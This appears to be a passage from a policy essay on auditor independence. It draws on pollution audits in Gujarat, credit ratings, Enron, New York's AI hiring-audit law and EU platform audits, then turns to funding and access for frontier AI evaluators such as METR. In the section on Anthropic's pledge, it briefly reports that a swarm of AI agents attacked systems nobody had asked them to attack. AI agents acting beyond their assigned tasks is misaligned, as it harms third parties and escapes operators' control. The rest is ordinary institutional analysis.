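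Access can take the place of fees in this calculation. A nonprofit evaluator might charge AI companies nothing but receive 1 million a year from donors because it can examine one company's unreleased models. If a harsh report would end that access and the donors would then leave, the nonprofit stands to lose the same 9 million as the paid auditor. It might also lose researchers who joined to work on the newest models. Some donors might instead give more after a harsh report, which would offset some of the loss. Still, an evaluator that refuses fees can lose access, and with it donations and staff.

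### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on fees comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where a court in 1996 ordered heavily polluting factories to submit yearly audits. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though the other rules looked strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years, they could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify any who filed false reports. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average, but proper sampling at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

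Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator. It covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, and about half of them, chosen at random, came under a new arrangement:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
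- Engineers from independent colleges made surprise visits to repeat a fifth of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the engineers' earned more.

Near the end, the engineers also repeated readings at plants still under the old system, without warning the auditors there. The starkest result was for soot and dust from boilers, where auditors had reported 93 percent of plants as within the legal limit but the engineers found 59 percent over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the engineers'. Apparently many auditors picked a number that would pass without looking too good. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed the plant complying.

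Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report compliance. Plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut it most. Plants had reason to fear a believable audit because the regulator punished serious violations, sometimes by cutting off a plant's electricity.

Some auditing firms worked under both arrangements at once, so Duflo and colleagues could compare the same firm's reports under each. The difference between the arrangements remained. The firms already knew how to measure pollution but mostly lacked a reason to report it.

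The experiment can't show which part of the arrangement caused the effect, because the plants received every part at once. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. An auditor could take higher pay and change nothing if nobody repeated the readings, and repeated readings would do little while plants still chose their auditors and rewarded the lenient ones. This also explains why Gujarat's old three-year limit failed. In the model above, such a limit cuts the value of a new client from 9 million to 1.71 million, since only two future fees remain. But a reputation for leniency also attracts other plants, so an auditor had more to gain from being lenient than one client's fees.

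Even the reformed auditors still reported too many readings just under the limit. Most of the plants made textiles, and auditors in another trade or country might respond differently. The trial also relied on measurements that a second team could repeat with the same instruments and compare, and AI evaluators often lack such measurements.

### Factories that pay for their own inspection

Gujarat's auditors sometimes invented their numbers, but dependence has a much smaller average effect on audits of factories that supply Western brands. Brands send auditors to check suppliers for child labor, unpaid wages, blocked exits and other violations of their codes of conduct. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzed 16,795 of these audits that one large company conducted at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009.

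When the factory or its agent paid for the audit, auditors reported 8 percent fewer violations than when the brand paid, about 5.9 instead of 6.5. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4 percent fewer than teams that didn't. The analysis compared audits of the same factory and controlled for the number of previous audits, so differences between good and bad factories can't explain these gaps. However, nobody recounted the violations, so a shorter list might occasionally be more accurate, for example if a returning auditor no longer mistook something harmless for a violation.

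Short and colleagues also tested whether some marks of a profession, such as degrees and training, predicted how many violations auditors found. Teams with a member who had a graduate degree did not find detectably more violations than other teams. Teams with more training in auditing skills, such as spotting a doctored payroll, did find more. Seven extra courses for the best-trained member were associated with about one more violation per audit. All-male teams reported fewer violations than all-female or mixed ones, possibly because most of the workers were women and talked more freely to female auditors.

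### Credit ratings and the borrowers who pay for them

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. They originally sold their ratings to investors. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. For those four years, the two largest agencies rated the same bonds, with issuers paying Moody's and investors still paying Standard & Poor's.

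Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used those years as a natural experiment. While investors were still paying Standard & Poor's, it rated bonds lower than Moody's did. After borrowers started paying, its ratings rose to Moody's level, but only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater because the borrower was likely to pay higher fees or had weaker credit. A general change in the agency's methods would probably have affected the other bonds too.

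Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, though, because borrowers who pay an agency may also show it confidential information. Other research on the same switch found that agencies paid by borrowers became better at predicting defaults relative to agencies paid by investors, and that their more optimistic ratings were associated with higher profits later. Investors aren't neutral customers either, since those who already own a bond want it to be rated well. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes evidence that agencies paid by investors lean toward their clients' positions, though less so when a company's shareholders are sophisticated enough to notice.

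The agencies did worse with the mortgage securities of the 2000s than with ordinary corporate bonds. Banks bundled thousands of risky home loans, divided the bundle into slices and needed top ratings to sell them. The agencies had little history for judging these securities, and a few large banks brought them a great deal of business. According to the commission that Congress created to investigate the 2008 crisis, Moody's eventually downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had given its highest rating in 2006. Former employees told the commission that Moody's had become preoccupied with revenue and market share after it went public in 2000.

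Ignorance explains part of this failure, since many economists also failed to foresee a nationwide fall in house prices. But Duflo and colleagues cite a study of one agency, by John Griffin and Dragon Tang, which suggests that some of the agency's staff knew better than the ratings it sold. The surveillance team, which monitored securities after their sale, judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side. Securities were more likely to be downgraded later when the two teams had disagreed most about them.

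The agencies survived the crisis and remained very profitable, even though a reputation for accuracy should have been their most valuable possession. The law professor Frank Partnoy had offered an explanation almost a decade earlier, in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999). He argued that the agencies were selling what he called regulatory licenses, and rejected the standard view that investors pay attention to ratings because agencies have earned their trust. American rules let many banks, insurers and funds hold certain bonds, or hold them more cheaply, only if an approved agency had rated them highly. A borrower therefore had to buy a rating to reach those investors, even if none of them believed it.

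The economist Lawrence White took a similar view in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee in 2009. He said regulators had given ratings the force of law and then made the rating business hard to enter by creating a category of recognized agencies in 1975. The category had only three members at the end of 2000. This resembles the pattern Stigler described, though in this case the regulators may have wanted only a convenient measure of risk.

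Companies with low ratings default much more often than those with high ones, so Partnoy's argument probably goes too far if it means that ratings give investors no information. It is stronger as an argument about incentives, because an agency loses little by being wrong when its customers must buy from it or one of two competitors. A law that required AI companies to get an approved evaluation could put evaluators in the same position. It would also give them the steady demand that accountants gained in 1933, so it could make the field more legitimate while weakening the pressure to be accurate.

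### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world when its client Enron, an energy trading company, collapsed in late 2001. Enron had used partnerships to hide debts, and Andersen had approved its accounts for years. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $52 million, slightly more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work.

By the late 1990s, accounting firms commonly sold other services to the companies they audited. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) reports that the major firms earned 66 percent of their revenue and 70 percent of their profits from non-audit work in 1999. In June 2000, the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed to ban auditors from selling many of these services to the companies they audited. To protect their fees, the firms lobbied hard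 against the rule and sharply increased their political donations, and members of Congress put pressure on the commission. The final rule allowed most of the consulting to continue as long as companies disclosed what they paid for it.

Staff also moved regularly from Andersen to Enron. Andersen's Professional Standards Group, an internal group of experts who held its auditors to strict rules, objected to some of Enron's accounting, but Andersen's leaders overruled it. As at the rating agency, people inside the firm had reached a better judgment than the one the public received.

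The illustrative model doesn't explain this case well. Andersen earned about $9.3 billion worldwide in 2001, and Enron supplied only around 0.6 percent of that. If Andersen's leaders had seen even a 1 percent chance that approving false accounts would destroy the firm, they should have been willing to lose Enron. Approving them did destroy the firm, as clients left and a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying documents. By the time the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, little of the firm remained.

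One answer is that an individual partner signs off on each audit. The partner in charge of a large account may owe their whole career to that client, while the risk falls on thousands of colleagues in other cities. Keeping Enron was enormously valuable to the partner in charge. Moore and colleagues accept this, but they think the model is also wrong about how people make such decisions.

### Bias that nobody chose

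Moore and colleagues argue that auditors' interests affect how they interpret the evidence in the first place, so most never face the choice economists usually assume, in which an auditor knows the truth and decides whether to tell it. They call this moral seduction. In the first year, an auditor lets a doubtful practice pass. The next year the client goes slightly further, and objecting would mean admitting that last year's approval was a mistake. In the third year, the auditor approves something that clearly breaks the rules, hoping the client will fix it soon. By the fourth year, the auditor and client are covering it up together, though the auditor never decided to become corrupt.

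Ordinary auditing may encourage bias. The client proposes the figures and the auditor only has to accept them, and people are more willing to accept someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves. An auditor who objects also risks angering the client immediately, while a lawsuit over a bad audit may come years later or never.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether auditors favor the companies that hire them. They gave 139 auditors from one of the largest American firms five invented cases that had no clear answer under the accounting rules. Half of the auditors imagined that the company had hired them, and the others that they worked for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounting 29 percent of the time and the second group 21 percent. The difference is modest, but the auditors had only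 imagined a client, and they had good reason to be careful because they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen.

In a second experiment, members of the public advised either the buyer or the seller of a fictional company. They then privately estimated its value and could earn money by matching the estimate of a panel of experts. Advisers to sellers put the value at $17.6 million on average and advisers to buyers at $9.8 million, while the experts had said $14 million. The advisers knew that their role had influenced them, but they thought it had moved their estimates by less than $1 million. The researchers paid them for their advice in one of three ways, which made no significant difference to the private estimates. With about 56 advisers split among the three, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of money, so it is better evidence that taking a side biases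 people than that fees don't bias them.

If this account is right, threats of punishment help less than the model implies, because people who believe they are being fair don't expect to be caught. Sincerity is also poor evidence of impartiality. An accountants' representative told the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2000 that auditors "would never be influenced" by their own financial well-being, and may well have believed it. Companies and regulators would do better to reduce the auditor's stake, or to have someone with no stake repeat the work.

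### When reputation keeps auditors honest

Auditors do often deliver bad news about clients who pay them. Economists have a good explanation, which is that a large firm has many other clients to lose if it is caught being dishonest. If each client is worth 9 million, as in the model, a firm that would lose more than ten of them in a scandal has enough reason to be honest even when the chance of detection is only 10 percent. Linda DeAngelo therefore argued in 1981 that larger audit firms should resist pressure better than small ones.

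Kenneth Reynolds and Jere Francis found in 2000 that local offices of the five largest accounting firms were no easier on their highest-paying clients and, if anything, reported on them more cautiously. Moore and colleagues list three studies which suggest that high consulting fees bias auditors and six that challenge that conclusion.

A German scandal shows that a lost reputation can be expensive for an auditor even without lawsuits. In 2002 it emerged that ComROAD, a maker of vehicle navigation equipment audited by KPMG, had invented most of its sales. German law had long protected auditors from large claims by shareholders, so investors had little reason to worry that lawsuits would ruin KPMG. Joseph Weber, Michael Willenborg and Jieying Zhang found that the share prices of KPMG's other German clients still fell by about 3 percent around the main events of the scandal. More clients than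 usual dropped KPMG that year.

Reputation worked there because KPMG's other clients needed investors to believe their accounts, so an auditor that had missed a fraud was worth less to them. In Gujarat, the plants wanted auditors who would report that they were within the limits, so leniency brought auditors business. In the rating market, borrowers needed an approved agency whether or not anyone believed its ratings. Whether reputation can be relied on therefore depends on what kind of reputation the paying customers want. Hunt's *Credit Rating Agencies and the "Worldwide Credit Crisis"* also stresses the limits of reputation, which are clearest with a new product, because the agency has no record to check. A new kind of AI evaluation has the same problem, and an evaluator with three or four possible clients has few others to lose if its reputation suffers.

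### Comfort without information

All of these cases involve false findings. Michael Power, who called auditing a ritual of verification, made a broader complaint in *The Audit Society* (1997). In the 1980s and 1990s, British governments extended auditing from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Power argued that when auditors can't examine the work itself, they examine the organization's own system for controlling it. The organization then produces records that auditors can check, and the auditor's signature reassures outsiders, though they learn little from it about the quality of the teaching or the surgery. When a scandal breaks, people blame the particular auditor and ask for more auditing, so their faith in audits survives.

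As early as 1932, the national body of American accountants said that auditors should look objective as well as be objective. After a run of business failures in the 1980s, according to Moore and colleagues, the profession set up committees and intensified peer review, but did not pursue more concrete standards or the threat of discipline. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in response to the Enron scandal.

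Power's argument interprets a whole society, so no single study could confirm or refute it. The evidence from Gujarat partly supports it. Regulators, auditors and factory owners there all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, yet the system had continued for thirteen years. But once the regulator could believe the reports, the same kind of audit led factories to pollute less. Factory inspections can also help. *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics* (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2016) identifies several conditions under which codes of conduct and monitoring are more likely to be accompanied by better labor standards.

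A reassuring audit can be more dangerous than none, though, because it gives brands less reason to check a factory themselves. In 2012, auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met SA8000, a respected standard for working conditions. A few weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows, which the standard forbids.

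## What did the first legally required AI audits produce?

Most brands inspect their suppliers' factories by choice. A legal requirement should stop companies from declining an audit, and it gives auditors steady work, as it gave accountants after 1933. New York City was the first place to require audits of commercial AI systems, and it began enforcing its law on hiring software in July 2023. The European Union's Digital Services Act led to the first yearly audits of very large online platforms in 2024. Both laws required audits before auditors had agreed on how to do them.

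### A ratio without a pass mark

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that scores, ranks or sorts job candidates or employees up for promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

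The auditor's main task is to compute an impact ratio for each group of candidates:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group.

The city's rules illustrate this with an invented tool that picks people for interviews. These are three of the fourteen groups in the example:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
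| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

The ratio for Native American women is below 0.8, which American regulators have long treated as a sign of possible discrimination. But the data include only 17 Native American women, and if the tool had selected one more, their ratio would have been 0.90. An auditor may leave a group out of the calculation if it makes up less than 2 percent of the data, as long as the summary gives the reason and the group's numbers.

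Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. In another of the city's examples, a tool scores candidates for "culture fit" and Asian women get a ratio of 0.33. The employer could publish that number and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

For tools that only give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can miss differences among the highest scores. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each are above the median. The impact ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity. But if the ten highest scores all belong to men and the employer interviews the top ten, no woman gets an interview. The required calculations also leave out age and disability, and they don't measure whether the tool picks people who are good at the job.

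Anyone who helped develop, distribute or use the tool can't be its independent auditor. Neither can anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or the tool's vendor, or has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. This definition is stricter than AEF-1 about owning shares, but like AEF-1's checklist, it doesn't cover recent past employment. It requires no training, license or accreditation, and lets the employer or vendor choose and pay the auditor.

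*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also don't specify how the auditor should get access to the tool, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. The steps they do specify are easy to automate. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino describe software that their company, Eticas.ai, built to help employers comply. Wilensky thought work this easy to program was a poor basis for a profession.

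### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for the required disclosures. The students found 18 audit reports, fewer than one for every twenty employers, and 13 notices to candidates.

The study can't show whether the other 373 employers were breaking the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have used them in ways the law doesn't cover. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other evidence. The law therefore doesn't cover an employer that gives a tool's score and an interview equal weight, and an outsider can't see the weights. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance", because the absence of an audit doesn't show whether an employer complied.

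The employers' discretion may also explain why nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. An employer that gets a bad result can stop using the tool, or decide that the law never covered it, and then it has no duty to publish. Publishing would also give evidence to any rejected candidate who wanted to sue. Most hiring tools may be fair by this measure, but the published audits are a poor guide to hiring tools in general.

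For *Auditing Work* (2024), Lara Groves and colleagues, including Metcalf, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved with the New York law and concluded that the law had not created an effective auditing regime. Industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of the tools the law covered. Auditors had trouble getting data, and people disagreed so widely about who was a legitimate auditor that the researchers identified four different auditor roles. Because the law left these matters unclear, auditors, vendors and employers decided in practice what it meant. Auditors would gain business from a broader law, so they had an interest in complaining that this one was too narrow, but the students' search suggests that their complaints were fair.

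### One problem or seventeen?

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is supposed to find the employers that outsiders can't. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement and called the system ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed the bias audits that 32 companies had posted and found one case of noncompliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential cases. The department did not use its formal workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, although it could have done both.

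The department also relied mainly on complaints. Three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. Even a working hotline would have missed many violations, because applicants can't complain about software they don't know exists. According to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing.

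An employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe up to $546,500, because each day of use counts as a new violation, with a maximum fine of $500 for the first and $1,500 for each later one. But fines deter employers only if they expect to be caught. If the Comptroller's staff were right, the city missed nearly all the problems even in the documents it reviewed, and an employer that posted nothing was probably even less likely to be caught.

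The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to train its staff, handle complaints properly and, where appropriate, ask employers to demonstrate their tools. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm's November warning to clients, reports that the department has more money, more staff and a new research division, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. Levine's plan for AI relies heavily on enforcing existing city laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

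Better enforcement would help with employers that ignore the law, but none of these steps would add a minimum ratio or cover employers that give a tool's score and an interview equal weight. Since January 2026, Illinois's amended human rights law has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and required notices about AI (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Local Law 144, by contrast, only requires employers to measure discrimination and publish the results.

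### The accountants get the platforms

New York gave auditors a precise formula for a small question. The European Union gave them very large questions and hardly any formulas.

The Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it meets dozens of obligations. These range from specific duties, such as telling people promptly what happened to content they reported, to broad ones, such as assessing and reducing "systemic risks" to fundamental rights, public debate and public health. The audits mostly cover a company's conduct, but they also include the algorithms that recommend posts and videos.

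The Act is stricter about auditors than New York's law. Auditors must have proven expertise in risk management, and their fee may not depend on the result. They may not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous year, and they may not audit the same company for more than ten consecutive years.

EY, Deloitte and KPMG, three of the largest accounting firms, won 17 of the first 19 audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the digital services acts first risk assessments* reports that many of these firms already had relationships with the platforms. FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI, a smaller specialist firm, audited Wikipedia. In Abbott's terms, accountants extended their jurisdiction to a new kind of work almost as soon as it existed. *DSA Audits*,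 from the DSA Observatory, a research project at the University of Amsterdam, questions whether experience checking financial and sustainability reports necessarily prepares a firm to judge how a platform is run.

An auditor can give a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counted the results of the first two rounds:

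| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 16 of 19 | 19 of 23 |
| Individual obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Individual obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Individual obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

These overall opinions look surprisingly harsh compared with those of Gujarat's factory auditors, who reported almost every factory as compliant. However, a few failures are enough for a negative overall opinion, and many failures concerned duties that are fairly easy to check. In 2025, for example, 43 percent of the reports gave a negative opinion on the duty to send timely decisions about reported content and explain how to challenge them.

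Auditors were much gentler about systemic risks. Albert read all nineteen reports from the first round and found that only X received any negative opinions on its handling of these risks. Most auditors checked whether a platform had documented a process for assessing risks and matched each risk with a countermeasure. Their recommendations also focused on procedure. In at least three reports, auditors advised the company to write a clearer policy on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, but didn't suggest that any particular feature should have had one. A platform could satisfy such an auditor by improving its paperwork, which makes decoupling easy.

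Part of the trouble was that nobody had defined what counted as a good assessment. The EU's audit rules, which Lexaris reproduces, require "reasonable assurance", as in financial auditing. Accountants have detailed rules on what makes a financial statement correct, but no comparable rules existed for assessing the risk that a recommendation algorithm poses to public debate.

Auditors disagreed even about narrower duties. The DSA Observatory compared audits of eight platforms on influencers' disclosure of advertising. The auditors found every platform compliant, although they seemed to understand the duty differently and tested it with varying rigor. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examined four reports on the largest social media platforms and found that auditors had assessed the algorithms with inconsistent methods and little technical depth. KPMG, which did some of these audits, largely agrees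 with the critics on this point. Its review describes inconsistent disclosure of testing methods and attributes the many comments on systemic risks to broad, subjective legal duties that need more official guidance.

### X changes its auditor

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, did give a clear judgment on systemic risks. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X said it had a separate assessment of the data risks but never produced it. X also had a policy of leaving some borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. FTI criticized X for treating this policy purely as a safety measure, when leaving the posts up might itself create risk.

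The European Commission was already investigating X over some of the duties FTI audited. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risks, partly because the Commission might reach a different conclusion. X hired another firm, BDO, for the second round of audits.

BDO, EY, Deloitte and KPMG all belong to the European Contact Group, an association of accounting firms. The group had advised auditors that they should often give no conclusion on a duty the Commission was investigating, because the Commission might have evidence they hadn't seen. Auditors followed this advice in the first round and gave no opinion on systemic risk duties for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. BDO did the same for X in the second round.

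The group's reason has some basis, since the Commission can demand documents that an auditor may never learn about. But auditors always work with incomplete evidence, and they could state their conclusion along with its limits. Albert thinks the unstated reason is fear of liability if the Commission later disagrees. The practice leaves the matters that worried the regulator most without an auditor's judgment, and investigations can last for years.

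Albert suspects that X wanted an auditor it could expect to withhold judgment. This is plausible, but one change of auditor can't prove it, and companies also switch because of price or poor service. Of the nineteen companies whose services went through both rounds, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. Most platforms may not have been looking for lenient opinions, or they may already have been comfortable with their auditors.

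FTI continued to give unwelcome opinions in the third round of audits, which platforms began publishing in late 2026. It rated Pornhub noncompliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). Pornhub argues that checking every visitor's age would endanger adults' privacy and push people to less safe sites. FTI rejected that argument, but Pornhub again refused to introduce the checks, and only the regulator can make a company act on an auditor's finding.

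The EU has a more active regulator than New York had. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules, and has since fined AliExpress €550 million in a case about illegal, unsafe and counterfeit goods. But it bases these decisions on its own investigations, so it isn't clear how much the audits contribute.

### Can competence come later?

Supporters of early mandates can reply that no field becomes competent until somebody pays for its work, so weak first audits are normal. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes the audit duties in the Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act as laying the foundations of an algorithmic auditing industry. American accounting is a good precedent, because Congress made financial audits compulsory six years before accountants adopted a rule about checking inventories.

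Events in Europe give this defense some support. Platforms must publish the audit reports, so researchers could compare them and point out where auditors had interpreted the same duty differently. In the second round, more auditors included a table of their conclusions on each obligation. The Commission also published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, and Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now measure their own procedures against them, so auditors in 2026 had a benchmark that auditors in 2024 lacked. The market is also growing. OpenAI will have to buy a yearly audit because the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

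The improvement in opinions between 2024 and 2025 is weaker evidence. Platforms may have corrected real faults, or auditors may have become more lenient. The second round also included four new services. KPMG's percentages for individual obligations exclude those on which auditors reached no conclusion, so a platform's share of positive opinions could rise because its auditor declined to judge the difficult ones.

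New York's experience is harder to reconcile with the defense. The law created little visible demand for audits, because employers could decide that it didn't apply to them, and much of the required audit was arithmetic. Without enforcement, employers had no reason to pay more for a thorough auditor.

Gujarat's pollution audits also show that time alone isn't enough to improve audits, since they got better only after a reform that included repeat readings. A second auditor with the same hiring data could repeat New York's calculations in an afternoon. A judgment about whether a platform has done enough to protect public debate would be much harder to repeat, because two careful auditors could disagree without either having made a mistake.

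## How independent are the evaluators of frontier AI companies?

X could replace its auditor, but European law required it to have one. Frontier AI companies can mostly choose whether to let outsiders test unreleased models or watch how the companies work. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both offered evaluators more access than before. An evaluator with that access can find out more but has more to lose if it annoys the company.

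### From a promise to six desks

Even the UK AI Security Institute, a government evaluator, needed Anthropic's permission to test its models before release. On September 10, Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic had declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. The institute had worked with Anthropic on earlier evaluations, and the refusal worried people inside the British government. The institute did test an early version of the next model, Mythos 5.2.

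Two days after that report, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies should slow down. He was concerned that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. As a first step, he promised that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) described the access as permanent, but Amodei had called it "ongoing", which leaves open the possibility that it will end.

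Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft soon made statements that the AI Evaluator Forum took as support for embedding evaluators, though the four had not agreed on much else. Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies could review each other's models. A White House official told Curi that the companies needed to agree on what they wanted, and the administration preferred that the industry find ways to police itself.

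On September 18, Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, and the Forum published its open letter on embedded evaluators. More than 100 people signed the letter, all in a personal capacity. It set five conditions:

1. Evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on their findings.
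2. Companies should admit several evaluators with different expertise, and encourage them to report where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms, and be able to speak directly to the company's board. Redactions should be temporary and protect only certain interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators should have funding that would survive such conclusions.
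5. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees who do similar work, apart from sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

These conditions go well beyond the companies' own guidance. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, describes three uses for outside assessors. They can check the company's own tests, for instance by repeating them, test the model with their own methods, or supply expertise the internal team lacks, which makes them closer to contractors than to judges. Under the guidance, the developer decides when and how deeply to involve them, and should give them "only the minimum information necessary". The Forum concedes that reviewers who read a company's documents learn how its safeguards are supposed to work but may not learn how they work in practice, which is a good argument for having evaluators work inside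 the company.

Under terms Anthropic announced on October 15, six METR employees got workspace, company equipment and the use of internal tools. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that they could publish their conclusions without a veto by Anthropic. Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and said it was in early discussions with several other organizations, including Hugging Face. It had already signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, though someone must still decide which evaluators are independent.

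METR published its first large assessment using the closer access on November 5. Later that month, OpenAI announced its own embedded assessors, including Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models.

### Who pays?

METR charges AI companies nothing, so it can't lose a fee by writing a harsh report, but it still has to raise money. In late 2025, METR said that each of its main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. One was regular assessment of the risk of losing control of AI. METR planned to do this work in partnership with AI companies, so losing access to them could also cost it donations.

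METR received about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which the conference organization TED runs to pool money from large donors. A more recent grant of $10 million has drawn the most criticism. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, traced it to a program at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. That program got its money from Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that Coefficient gave RAND the money on the understanding that METR would get it, but admits having no proof.

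This is an indirect route for influence. The donors would have to care about a particular METR report, tell Coefficient what they wanted, and have Coefficient pass that on through RAND. Nobody has shown that this happened. But the donors could influence METR without giving instructions if its staff know where their money comes from, and people at nonprofits that hope for a second grant usually know this.

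Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some of these donors have moved their AI shares into charitable vehicles. That removes most of the personal profit but may not remove the conflict, because a charity that holds Anthropic shares will have more to give away if Anthropic does well. Evaluators who depend on that charity could then benefit from the success of a company they evaluate, even though the company pays them nothing.

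AI companies also give METR free tokens, the units of text in which they measure and sell use of their models. Gyges regards the tokens as payment, since METR could in theory resell them for many millions of dollars. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* treats credits from a provider as giving an evaluator only partial control of its resources, because the provider can withdraw them, but counts a charitable grant as the evaluator's own for as long as the grant lasts.

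The tokens' resale value probably matters less than how METR uses them. Tokens spent on testing a company's model are a form of access, and are no more a bribe than letting accountants see the company's books. Tokens spent on other research are closer to a gift. METR says it uses the access and tokens for evaluations, research and engineering, so both descriptions apply. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the free tokens in its Anthropic assessment mostly to analyze data. METR's dependence on the companies would be easier to judge if it published how many tokens each company gave it and what they would have cost.

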